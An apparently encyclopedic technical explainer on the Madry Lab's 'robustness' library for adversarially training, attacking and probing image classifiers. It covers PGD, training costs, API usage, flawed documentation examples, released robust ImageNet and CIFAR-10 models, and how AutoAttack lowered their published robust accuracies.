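# The Madry Lab's "robustness" library and its released robust models

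## What the library is and the problem it addresses

"robustness" is an open-source Python library for training image classifiers, attacking them and optimizing their inputs. Students in the Madry Lab, Aleksander Mądry's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released it in 2019. It runs on PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. Users can train classifiers that resist small, deliberate changes to an image, or download ones the students published with the code. A joint project with Microsoft Research added a larger set of these classifiers in 2020.

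### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect of these changes on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. After ordinary training, the paper's larger network had a clean accuracy (accuracy on unmodified test images) of 95.2%, but its accuracy fell to 3.5% under attack.

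A figure like the second one means little unless we know which changes the attacker may make. The set of permitted changes is called the threat model. Here it always includes every change up to a maximum size, written ε (epsilon), and size is commonly measured in one of two ways.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and training code rescales these to run from 0 to 1, so an ε of 8/255 (about 0.031) is eight of the original levels. A red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every value in the image at once by up to eight levels, raising some and lowering others.

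The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. An ℓ2 budget therefore applies to the image as a whole. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker could change a single value by half its range, or all 3,072 by a little over 2/255 each. Changing all of them by 8/255 would take an ℓ2 budget of about 1.74. An ε in one norm therefore can't be compared directly with an ε in the other.

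The pixel scale also causes confusion. Mądry and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 limit as ε = 8, on the 0 to 255 scale, but the limit for MNIST's handwritten digits as ε = 0.3, on the 0 to 1 scale. The library uses the 0 to 1 scale, so anyone who copied 8 into its ℓ∞ setting would let the attacker replace the image entirely.

Neither norm covers everything an attacker might try. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) pointed to rotations, translations and smooth deformations as alternatives, and said that the right threat model depends on the application. The two norms are popular largely because they are simple to state and give researchers a common benchmark.

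### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights so that the loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, is small on average over the training images. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the worst loss that any permitted change could cause:

minimize over θ:  (1/n) Σᵢ max { L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here θ stands for the weights, xᵢ for one of n training images, yᵢ for its correct label, δ for the change to the image and L for the loss. The inner maximum is the attack, and training adjusts θ to minimize the resulting loss. If the true inner maximum is small for an image, no change within ε can fool the network on that image. This property is stronger than resistance to a list of known attacks, and it was a large part of the formulation's appeal for Mądry and colleagues.

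Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so projected gradient descent (PGD) is used to approximate it. PGD starts from the original image, or from a random point within ε of it, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction that raises the loss fastest. It takes a small step in that direction and, if the step leaves the permitted set, moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. It then repeats the process from the new image.

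In the ℓ∞ case, each step moves every value up or down by the same small amount, according to the sign of its gradient, and "moving back" means clipping each change to between −ε and ε. In the ℓ2 case, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two levels each and a limit of eight levels. A value that kept moving in one direction from the original image would reach the limit after four steps, so seven steps leave some room for other values to change direction.

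The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that takes less computation, covers the full distance ε in a single step. Training on FGSM examples worked poorly, at least with the original form of the attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained their larger CIFAR-10 network this way, it overfitted to one narrow kind of change, reaching 95.1% accuracy against FGSM but 0.0% against PGD.

The evidence that PGD works better is experimental. For several images from each dataset, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The end points lay far apart, but their losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients would not find points with much higher loss than PGD does. Training also needs the outer minimization to work, and for this they drew on Danskin's theorem, a classical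 result in optimization. By this theorem, the gradient at the worst-case input is, under certain conditions, a valid direction for improving the weights. Those conditions don't strictly hold for their networks, but the loss went down steadily in practice.

None of this is a proof, and the same paper contains a case where PGD failed. The MNIST network had been trained against ℓ∞ changes. When it was tested against ℓ2 changes, PGD found no adversarial examples, even when the changes were large enough to alter what a person would see. An attack that doesn't use gradients showed that the network was much more brittle than this result suggested. The network had learned to threshold its input pixels, which probably hid the gradient from PGD. Robust accuracy, meaning accuracy after a stated attack within a stated threat model, is therefore best read as an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

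With that caveat, adversarial training produced a large gain on CIFAR-10. The trained network kept 45.8% accuracy against 20-step PGD, while an ordinary network kept almost none. Mądry and colleagues still called this result "far from satisfactory".

### The costs of a robust model

Robust training also lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 95.2% to 87.3% for that CIFAR-10 network. Tsipras and colleagues argued that some loss may be unavoidable, and illustrated this with a simple mathematical model. One feature of the input matches the label 95% of the time, while many others each lean only very slightly towards it. Averaging the weak features gives better than 99% accuracy, but an attacker who shifts each one by twice its lean makes them all point to the wrong label. They proved that any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on this task has at most 19% robust accuracy, whereas one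 that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both. Because they designed the task to have this property, the proof shows that such a trade-off can exist, but not that it exists for photographs. Their experiments were consistent with a trade-off, since clean accuracy fell as the attacker grew stronger when they trained on the full training sets.

The other main drawback is the extra computation. Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch of images. Every PGD step adds another forward and backward pass, because the gradient must be computed on the image produced by the previous step. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with K attack steps takes roughly K + 1 times the computation of ordinary training, which is about four times for three steps and eight times for seven.

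Their measured slowdowns were a little below what the formula gives. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network took 780 minutes to train, and one trained on seven-step PGD took 5,418 minutes, or 6.9 times as long. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, seven-step training took 6.4 times as long as ordinary training.

A factor of seven is inconvenient on CIFAR-10 but a serious obstacle on ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. An ordinary ImageNet training run might pass through the data 90 times. With three attack steps, the run takes about as much computation as 360 ordinary passes, and with seven steps, about 720. The lab's 2020 ImageNet models used three steps. Shafahi and colleagues noted that two earlier groups had used 53 and 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet, far more than most organizations have.

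The main reason to share trained models is that one group pays for the training and everyone else can study the result. Sharing the attack code matters because a weak or faulty attack makes a model look more robust than it is. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) lists a string of published defenses that stronger attacks later defeated. A common implementation doesn't make an attack strong, but it lets other people rerun the test and see exactly which settings produced a number.

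The computational argument has weakened since 2019, at least for small images. Shafahi and colleagues reused a single backward pass for both the attack and the weight update, and trained a robust ImageNet model in two days on four processors. Wong and colleagues went back to the one-step attack and found that training with it works if the attack starts from a random point instead of the original image. They trained a CIFAR-10 model to 45% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 in six minutes, compared with 80 hours for the 2017 method.

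That comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the one-step attack, because much of the saving came from general tricks for fast training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and better learning-rate schedules. When Wong and colleagues used the same tricks with seven-step PGD, training took about 69 minutes and reached 50.7% robust accuracy, while their best one-step run took 12 minutes and reached 46.1%. One-step training is also fragile. When the step was too large, robust accuracy dropped to zero, a failure they named "catastrophic overfitting". Researchers are still working on this problem. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, includes plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging how well other methods overcome it.

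### From challenge code to a general library

The lab had been releasing code for two years before the library appeared. It issued two public challenges with its 2017 paper, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. MadryLab's *mnist challenge* (2017) provided six Python scripts and a configuration file, and invited people to break a particular network. The lab published the training code and architecture but at first kept the weights secret, releasing only a cryptographic hash so that people could later verify the file. It released the MNIST weights in October 2017. MadryLab's *cifar10 challenge* followed the same plan, and its weights came out in December.

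The MNIST leaderboard is a useful check on the claims for PGD. The lab's own strongest entry, 100-step PGD with 50 random restarts, left the network with 89.62% accuracy. Outside researchers had the weights for more than four years, and their best submitted attack, from August 2021, reduced accuracy to 88.00%. The lab stopped taking submissions in May 2022. For this network and threat model, PGD came within two percentage points of the best submitted attack. However, MNIST is an easy dataset, and the result does not cover ℓ2 changes, for which PGD had already given an inaccurate estimate of robustness on a network of the same kind.

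The next release, MadryLab's *ResNet ImageNet Code*, accompanied the 2018 paper on robustness and accuracy. Its first files date from 6 June 2018. It provided training scripts, a notebook for producing adversarial examples and three models trained on a restricted version of ImageNet. One model was trained normally, one against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.005 and one against ℓ2 changes of up to 1.0. Like the later package, the release combined code with trained models, but it served a single paper.

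The lab created the "robustness" repository on 21 August 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source projects. It chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the code, including commercially, if they keep the copyright notice. The first packaged version, MadryLab's *Tools for Robustness*, had a suggested citation with a blank author field. The documentation later listed Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and Dimitris Tsipras as authors. A later version of the README adds Hadi Salman, so papers may cite the same library with either four or five authors.

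The students intended the library for general work with neural networks, not only for research on robustness. MadryLab's *robustness package*, the front page of the documentation, describes its purpose as making neural networks flexible and easy to train, evaluate and explore. The students used it in almost all of their projects, "whether they involve adversarial training or not!" BREEDS, one of the projects on that page, is a set of benchmarks for how classifiers cope with unfamiliar subtypes of a class, which is a different problem from adversarial examples. MadryLab's *Using robustness as a general training library* gives the practical motive, which is that the library had saved the students a great deal of time on boilerplate code and custom changes to training.

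### Versions and upkeep

Version 1.1 came out on 1 November 2019. According to MadryLab's *CHANGELOG*, it let users build custom datasets from ImageNet's classes and update only some of a network's weights, as transfer learning (adapting a trained model to a new task) often requires. It also added cyclic learning rates, one of the techniques Wong and colleagues later used to speed up training.

Version 1.2, released on 5 July 2020, was the largest update. It added new ImageNet models, support for the OpenImages and Places365 datasets, and mixed-precision training, which does some of the arithmetic with fewer digits to save time. It also improved the random starting point for ℓ2 attacks and fixed a bug that prevented interrupted runs from restoring their optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Several command-line options were renamed, so training commands written for version 1.1 may need editing.

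After that the changes were small. MadryLab's *Releases* lists version 1.2.1 in August 2020, which added the BREEDS datasets, and version 1.2.1.post2 on 1 December, which added support for the SqueezeNet family of small networks and a fix for PyTorch 1.7. The latter is still the newest packaged version, according to Anaconda's 2026 package listing, *robustness*.

The repository continued to receive code after the package's last release in 2020. Ecosyste.ms recorded 113 commits from 13 people, 28 open issues and a last code push on 11 January 2024. That record dates from October 2024, so there may have been later pushes. An undated count, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / MadryLab / robustness issue stats*, shows only four new issues and one proposed code change over the preceding year. The lab had not marked the project as archived in the October 2024 record, but there has been no new release, so anyone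 installing the package today gets the 2020 version.

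## Training models and manipulating inputs with the library

Users can run the library from the command line or import it into their own Python code. Both methods rely on the same few objects, and a single training job uses nearly all of them.

### A training job from start to finish

The user starts by creating a dataset object with the path to the images. MadryLab's *robustness.datasets module* documents a class for each supported dataset, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The object already holds the number of image classes, the mean and standard deviation of the pixel values, and the random alterations to apply to training images. Its `make_loaders` method returns one loader for training images and one for test images, both of which deliver the data in batches.

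The function `make_and_restore_model` then builds the network. It requires the dataset and an architecture, which can be a name such as `resnet50` (a common 50-layer image classifier) or a PyTorch network the user has written. If the user also provides the path to a checkpoint (a file of trained weights), the function loads those weights. According to MadryLab's *robustness.model_utils module*, it returns both the model and the checkpoint, and most of the example code discards the checkpoint.

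The library returns the network inside a wrapper, `AttackerModel`, which contains the attack code. Calling the wrapper on a batch of images gives ordinary predictions. If the call also includes labels and `make_adv=True`, the wrapper first searches for adversarial versions of the images, then returns those versions and its predictions on them.

The wrapper normalizes images using the dataset's mean and standard deviation, so its input should be raw values from 0 to 1. If the user has already normalized the images, the wrapper normalizes them again and the attack clips them to the wrong range. By default, even an ordinary call returns both the predictions and the images. An example in MadryLab's *robustness.attacker module* treats the result of `model(x)` as the predictions alone, which is correct only with `with_image=False`.

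The function `train_model` runs the training. For adversarial training, the user must choose the norm, ε and the attack's step size. A helper, `check_and_fill_args`, raises an error if any of these is missing and fills in the other settings. The main defaults, from MadryLab's *robustness.defaults module*, are:

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs (passes through the training data) | 150 | 200 |
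| Batch size | 128 | 256 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Epochs between tenfold cuts in the learning rate | 50 | 50 |
| Attack steps | 7 | 7 |
| Random start | off | off |
| Random restarts | 0 | 0 |
| Image the attack returns | best iterate | best iterate |

The "best iterate" is the image with the highest loss at any point in the attack (or the lowest, if the attack minimizes loss), which may not be the last one. K attack steps multiply the computation by roughly K + 1, so the default robust run takes about as much computation as 1,200 ordinary passes over CIFAR-10 or 1,600 over ImageNet.

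Users can replace most parts of this process. MadryLab's *Using robustness as a general training library (Part 2)* gives examples with new losses, noisy labels, new architectures and extra logging. Anyone who changes the training loss must also supply a separate version for the attack. The training loss is a single value for the whole batch, but the attack needs a value for each image so that it can keep the best iterate for each.

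Results go into a store created by Cox, the lab's small logging library. Each run has its own folder, which holds the latest and best checkpoints and a file of tables. The `metadata` table records the run's arguments, including its attack settings. The `logs` table records accuracy and loss during training. The example in MadryLab's *Training and evaluating networks via command line* finds the best epoch by clean accuracy (`nat_prec1`), but for a robust model, robust accuracy (`adv_prec1`) is usually more relevant.

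After training, `eval_model` measures clean accuracy and, on request, robust accuracy. The command-line equivalent is `--eval-only 1`, with `--adv-eval 1` to include the attack. This separate test is worth running even though the training log already contains robust accuracies. In MadryLab's *robustness.train module*, training and the tests run during it use the same attack settings, so a default run logs accuracy against only a seven-step attack.

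### Attacks as optimization over the input

The library's central design choice is to treat an attack as a general optimization problem in which the image is optimized. The search follows the same loop as PGD, and MadryLab's *Input manipulation with pre-trained models* shows how users can replace the loss function, which defines the goal of the search, or the step class, which defines how the image may change.

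A step class must have three methods. `step` moves the image along the gradient, `project` returns it to the permitted set, and `random_perturb` supplies a random starting point. Write x₀ for the original image, x for the current one, g for the gradient, α for the step size and "clip" for limiting every value to between 0 and 1. The ℓ2 class then computes

z = x + α · g / ‖g‖₂

x ← clip( x₀ + (z − x₀) · min{1, ε / ‖z − x₀‖₂} )

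and the ℓ∞ class computes

z = x + α · sign(g)

x ← clip( x₀ + max{−ε, min{ε, z − x₀}} )

In each pair, the first line is `step` and the second is `project`. An ordinary attack raises the loss on the correct label. For a targeted attack, the user sets `targeted` to True and supplies the label the network should be tricked into giving, and the same loop lowers the loss on that label.

ARES, another robustness library, has the same structure. thu-ml's *Source code for ares.utils.adv* contains an `AttackerStep` class with these three methods and an ℓ∞ class with the update above. But the ARES function that generates adversarial examples adds random noise even when its random-start setting is off, while the Madry Lab's default attack starts from the unmodified image. Nominally similar settings in the two libraries may therefore train models against somewhat different attacks.

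MadryLab's *Index* lists three more step classes. `UnconstrainedStep` ignores ε and follows the raw gradient, only keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. `FourierStep` does the same but represents the image as a sum of waves of different frequencies, which tends to give nicer-looking images. Its `to_image` method turns the result back into pixels. Neither class scales the gradient to a fixed length, so a step size that works for ℓ2 can be far too small or too large here. MadryLab's inversion example uses a step size of 1 in the ℓ2 version and 5,000 in the Fourier version. `RandomStep` is for training on images with large amounts of random noise.

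A further option, `est_grad`, estimates the gradient without looking inside the network. It imitates an attacker who can see the network's outputs but not its weights. The user chooses a radius R and a number of queries N, and the library computes

∇f(x) ≈ Σᵢ f(x + R·δᵢ) · δᵢ

where f is the loss and the δᵢ are random directions. It draws only N/2 directions and uses each one together with its opposite. A pair therefore contributes [f(x + Rδ) − f(x − Rδ)] · δ, so the estimate leans towards δ if the loss is higher on that side. The sum is not divided by N or R, but this makes no difference to the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ classes, which discard the gradient's length anyway. The option is slow, since every step needs N evaluations of the network. It is still a useful check on a model that may be hiding its gradients, as the lab's MNIST network did under ℓ2 attack.

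### Choosing a step size

The step size has no default, and the documentation's examples differ widely. One way to compare them is to add the lengths of all the steps and divide by ε. A ratio of 1 means the attack can just reach the edge of the permitted set, and a ratio of 2 means it can cross from one side to the other.

| Example | Norm | ε | Step size | Steps | Total ÷ ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
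| Training on CIFAR-10, in Python | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20 | 60 |
| Training on Restricted ImageNet, command line | ℓ2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 7 | 1.2 |
| Testing on CIFAR-10, command line | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 20 |
| Front-page attack on CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 0.01 | 100 | 20 |
| README evaluation rule, at ε = 0.5 | ℓ2 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 20 | 2.5 |

The first row is unusual because its step size, 1.5, is three times the radius of the permitted ball around the original image, 0.5. The first step lands outside the ball, and `project` pulls the image back to the surface. Every later step overshoots too, because a step of 1.5 from any point in the ball ends at least 1.0 from the original. (Clipping to the 0 to 1 range can leave the image slightly inside the surface.) After each projection, the new direction from the original is made up of one part old displacement and three parts current gradient. The attack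 therefore makes 20 large jumps around the surface and can't refine a promising point with small moves. The library keeps the best iterate, so later jumps can't undo a good early one, but these would still be poor settings for measuring robustness.

For its published accuracy figures, the lab used a more careful rule, given in the library's README, which sets the step size to 2.5 × ε / number of steps. With ε = 0.5, this gives 0.0625 for 20 steps and 0.0125 for 100. The steps always add up to 2.5ε, slightly more than the ball's diameter of 2ε, so adding steps makes the search finer without making it longer. In the Restricted ImageNet example, by contrast, the attack needs six of its seven steps just to reach the edge of the ball.

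### Representation inversion

Because users can replace the loss, the attack code also works as a tool for studying what a network has learned. The documentation's main example is representation inversion. A network's representation of an image is the set of activations in the layer just before the final classifier. Inversion starts from noise and looks for an image whose representation matches that of a chosen target image. The technique is older than the library. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, applied it to robust models. If R(x) is the representation of image x and t is the target image, the library's version minimizes

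‖R(x) − R(t)‖₂ / ‖R(t)‖₂

A value of 0 means a perfect match. An all-zero representation would score 1 for any target, so the division makes scores comparable between images.

The procedure on CIFAR-10 is short:

1. Run the target images through the model with `with_latent=True`, which returns their representations along with the predictions.
2. Write a loss function that computes the distance above for each image.
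3. Create the seed images. Each is plain grey (0.5 everywhere) plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.
4. Call the model on the seeds with `make_adv=True`, the target representations in place of labels, the new loss, ε = 1000, a step size of 1 and 10,000 steps. `targeted` must be True, or the search will move away from the target.

Setting ε to 1000, compared with 0.5 in training, effectively removes the limit on how far the image can change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so two images can be at most √3,072, or about 55, apart in the ℓ2 norm. For 224 × 224 ImageNet images, the maximum is about 388. The ℓ2 class is still convenient because it makes every step the same length regardless of the gradient's size. A step of length 1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 4.6 on the 0–255 scale. Steps this large can't settle exactly on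 a minimum, so it helps that the library returns the best iterate. When the model is robust, the result resembles the target photograph.

The loss function also needs the `fake_relu` option. A ReLU passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose one unit in the target's representation has the value 1.2, but for the seed image the unit's input to the ReLU is −0.3, so its output is 0. A small change to that input would still give 0, so the gradient through the ReLU is also 0 and the search has no gradient to follow to raise this unit. A fake ReLU gives the same output, but the library computes its gradient as if the input had passed through unchanged. The search can then push the input up from −0.3 until the unit becomes active.

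Inactive units are a bigger problem in feature visualization than in inversion. Feature visualization searches for an image that activates one chosen unit as strongly as possible. If that unit is inactive for the seed image, the true gradient is zero for every pixel and the image never changes. In inversion, other units are usually active, so the image can still change.

Users with a custom architecture have to implement `with_latent` and `fake_relu` themselves. If their network lacks these, they can set `add_custom_forward=True`, which allows training and ordinary attacks but not the inversion procedure above.

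### Weak settings and faulty examples

The default attack settings suit training better than evaluation, because seven steps from the unmodified image with no restarts make a weak test. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) name badly tuned attack settings as a frequent pitfall and trace some failures of PGD to its step size. A more careful test with this library would use a random start, several restarts and at least 20 steps, with the step size set by the README's rule. Restarts only help with a random start, because repeated attacks from the same point would follow the same path.

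Training with a single attack step to save time should use the random start, because without it, an ℓ∞ step of size ε starts from the unmodified image and is plain FGSM.

The targeted attack example on the documentation's front page, which also appears in the README, needs correcting before use. A comma is missing after the `targeted` setting, so Python rejects the script. The call to `make_and_restore_model` includes an argument, `state_dict_path`, that is not in the function's documented signature. The attack call passes `make_adv`, a name the script never defines, instead of `make_adv=True`.

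These three errors stop the program, so users will notice them. A fourth is easier to miss. To choose a wrong target class, the script adds a random number to the correct label and wraps around at 10, but the random number runs from 0 to 8. One time in nine it is 0, and the "attack" then pushes the image towards its correct class. If the attack would otherwise leave 50% accuracy, this mistake could raise the figure to about 56%. The numbers should run from 1 to 9:

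```
shift = ch.randint_like(label, low=1, high=10)
wrong = (label + shift) % 10
logits, adv = model(im, wrong, make_adv=True, **attack_kwargs)
```

The example of training with noisy labels has the same slip. It is meant to change 10% of the labels but changes about 8.9%.

The walkthrough's sample code for an ℓ2 step class has a subtler fault that affects anyone who uses it as a template. Its random start applies the limit ε to each colour channel across the whole batch instead of to each image. With 128 images in a batch, each one starts only about 0.15ε from the original. Version 1.2 improved the library's own ℓ2 random start, but the sample code still has this fault.

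The command-line page has smaller errors. Its log-reading example saves a table as `l_df` and then refers to `ldf`, and it omits the `.df` needed to access the data. The page also describes a table of checkpoints that version 1.2 removed and gives two different names for the best checkpoint file.

### Grouping ImageNet classes

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are often more than an experiment needs, so the library includes tools for merging them. The simplest option is Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, monkey, fish, crab and insect. These cover 203 of the original classes, but 118 of those are dog breeds, so a classifier that always predicted "dog" would be right about 58% of the time on the standard test images, which contain equal numbers from each original class. Accuracy on this dataset therefore needs a different baseline from accuracy on the full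 ImageNet.

Users who want other groupings can build them from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. MadryLab's *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet* also offers five ready-made sets with 9 to 16 classes. A `balanced` option cuts every class to the size of the smallest, which keeps the dog class from being larger than the others.

The BREEDS tools use a similar hierarchy, but to put different subtypes of each broad class in the training and test sets. A cat-and-dog classifier might train on tabby cats and Labradors, then be tested on Persian cats and poodles. The four ready-made versions are Entity13, Entity30, Living17 and Nonliving26.

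The code in MadryLab's *Creating BREEDS subpopulation shift benchmarks* tests models on the wrong data. It creates a dataset of unfamiliar subtypes, `dataset_target`, but builds the test loaders from `dataset_source`, which holds the familiar ones. The script runs normally, so a user who copied it could conclude that a model performs well on subtypes it has never seen. Calling `dataset_target.make_loaders` instead fixes the problem.

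## Choosing a released model and reading its accuracy figures

Users who don't want to run robust training themselves can download a model from one of two sets. The 2019 models came out with the library and cover CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The 2020 models cover only ImageNet, but with many more architectures and values of ε.

### What each set contains

Every 2019 model is a ResNet-50. Four robust ones classify CIFAR-10 images and three classify ImageNet images. Each has its own ε-train, the limit on changes during training, and the lab tested each at several values of ε-test, the limit during evaluation. These are the accuracies in the library's README for the CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ2 changes, using PGD with 100 steps:

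| ε-test (ℓ2) | Standard model | ε-train 0.25 | ε-train 0.5 | ε-train 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 95.25% | 92.77% | 90.83% | 81.62% |
| 0.25 | 7.34% | 81.19% | 82.31% | 75.53% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 62.13% | 70.11% | 68.61% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 20.66% | 40.22% | 52.61% |
| 2.0 | 0.00% | 0.46% | 4.97% | 18.05% |

The models trained against ℓ∞ changes had these accuracies under the same attack:

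| Model | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε-train 8/255 | 87.03% | – | 53.29% | 17.62% |
| ImageNet, ε-train 4/255 | 62.42% | 33.38% | 12.73% | 1.37% |
| ImageNet, ε-train 8/255 | 47.91% | 33.03% | 19.52% | 4.82% |

The remaining ImageNet model, trained at ℓ2 3.0, has a clean accuracy of 57.90%. Its accuracy drops to 50.67% under changes of up to 1.0 and to 35.09% under changes of up to 3.0. The standard ImageNet ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.13%, which falls to about 3% in the weakest of these tests, ℓ2 0.5, and to almost zero in the others.

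The students did not tune hyperparameters for these models. They reused the settings for standard training and expected that tuning would add a few percentage points of robust accuracy.

The 2020 set has 67 models, 57 of them robust. The lab trained them all from scratch for 90 epochs with batches of 512 images and an initial learning rate of 0.1, which it divided by 10 every 30 epochs. For the robust models, the training attack took three steps of 2ε/3 each.

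Four architectures come in nine ℓ2 strengths from 0.01 to 5, and three of the four also come in five ℓ∞ strengths from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The clean accuracies at some of these settings are:

| Architecture | Standard | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1 | ℓ2 3 | ℓ2 5 | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 65.49% | 62.32% | 53.12% | 45.59% | 63.46% | 52.49% | 42.11% |
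| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 73.16% | 70.43% | 62.83% | 56.13% | 72.05% | 63.86% | 54.53% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 76.97% | 75.11% | 73.41% | 66.90% | 60.94% | 74.65% | 68.41% | 60.82% |
| WideResNet-50-4 | 77.91% | 76.52% | 75.51% | 69.67% | 65.20% | – | – | – |

WideResNet-50-2 and WideResNet-50-4 are versions of ResNet-50 with layers two and four times as wide. Larger networks lose less accuracy from robust training. With ℓ2 robust training at ε = 3, accuracy drops 16.7 points for ResNet-18 and 8.2 points for WideResNet-50-4. Six other architectures each come in a standard version and a robust version trained at the same ε. DenseNet-161 drops from 77.37% to 66.12%, while ShuffleNet, a small network designed for phones, drops from 64.25% to 42.87%.

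### Choosing a norm and an ε

A user concerned about a particular attacker should start with a model trained in the same norm, since the lab tested each model only against changes in its own norm. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 change with ε = 3.0, spread evenly, moves each value by about two of the 255 levels. At the low end of the range, an ε of 0.01 lets an attacker who saves the result as an ordinary image file change at most six values, by one level each. Models trained with such small limits offer no practical protection, and the lab made them to study how robustness affects transfer learning.

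The tables contain exceptions to the obvious rule of choosing a model whose ε-train equals the largest change one expects. On ImageNet, the models trained at 4/255 and 8/255 have almost equal accuracy against changes of 4/255 (33.38% and 33.03%), but the second model's clean accuracy is 14.5 points lower. It is more accurate only against larger changes, and even at 8/255 it classifies fewer than one image in five correctly.

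On CIFAR-10, the model trained at an ℓ2 ε of 0.5 is more accurate than the one trained at 0.25 even against changes of 0.25 (82.31% versus 81.19%). But its accuracy on unmodified images is 1.9 points lower, so it makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 63% of images are attacked. For the two ImageNet models, with attacks of 8/255, the break-even share is 68%. In most applications, far fewer images will be attacked, which favours the smaller ε-train unless mistakes under attack do much more harm than ordinary ones.

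Accuracy differences of about one percentage point deserve little weight, because the lab released only one training run for each setting and the robust accuracies come from an attack that was too weak.

### Why the published robust accuracies are too high

The README gives two accuracy figures for every test, one against 20-step PGD and one against 100-step PGD. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model, they are 53.49% and 53.29%. Because the two were so close, the lab's students did not try more steps. AutoAttack, a stronger attack, later lowered the model's measured accuracy to 49.25%.

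AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Two of the four are improved versions of PGD, and they account for nearly all of the difference between a model's PGD accuracy and its AutoAttack accuracy.

The first improvement concerns the step size. With ε at 8 levels, the README's rule sets the step size to one level for the 20-step attack and 0.2 levels for the 100-step attack. The longer attack therefore mostly follows a similar path in smaller steps and tends to end near the same local peak of the loss. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum on other robust models for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, and the loss levelled off too low every time.

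Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε (16 levels here), large enough to cross the whole permitted set. At set points in the run, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image found so far.

The second improvement concerns the loss. Ordinary PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, which only pushes the image away from its correct class. AutoAttack also runs Auto-PGD with a loss that pulls the image towards one chosen wrong class. If z_y is the network's score for the correct class, z_t its score for the chosen class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ its highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores, the attack raises

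−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The targeted DLR loss becomes positive once the chosen wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change this loss, whereas the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can shrink to zero when a network is very confident. AutoAttack runs its search with this loss once for each of nine wrong classes, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10 and the nine highest-scoring ones on ImageNet.

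Croce and Hein tested four of the 2019 models and gave the result of each attack separately:

| Model and ε | 100-step PGD (README) | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, nine targets | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 53.29% | 51.72% | 49.32% | 49.25% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 70.11% | 69.62% | 69.24% | 69.24% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 33.38% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 27.6% |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 3.0 | 35.09% | 31.5% | 28.3% | 28.3% |

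For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model, changing how the attack moves lowered measured accuracy by 1.6 points, and targeting specific wrong classes lowered it by another 2.4. The other two attacks, one of which uses no gradients, found almost nothing more. Targeting mattered more than the new loss. Without a target class, an attack using a version of that loss left the model with 52.65% accuracy, making it weaker than the same approach with plain cross-entropy. An attack that only moves away from the correct class can get stuck on the way to one wrong class while another is within reach, and extra steps don't help it change course.

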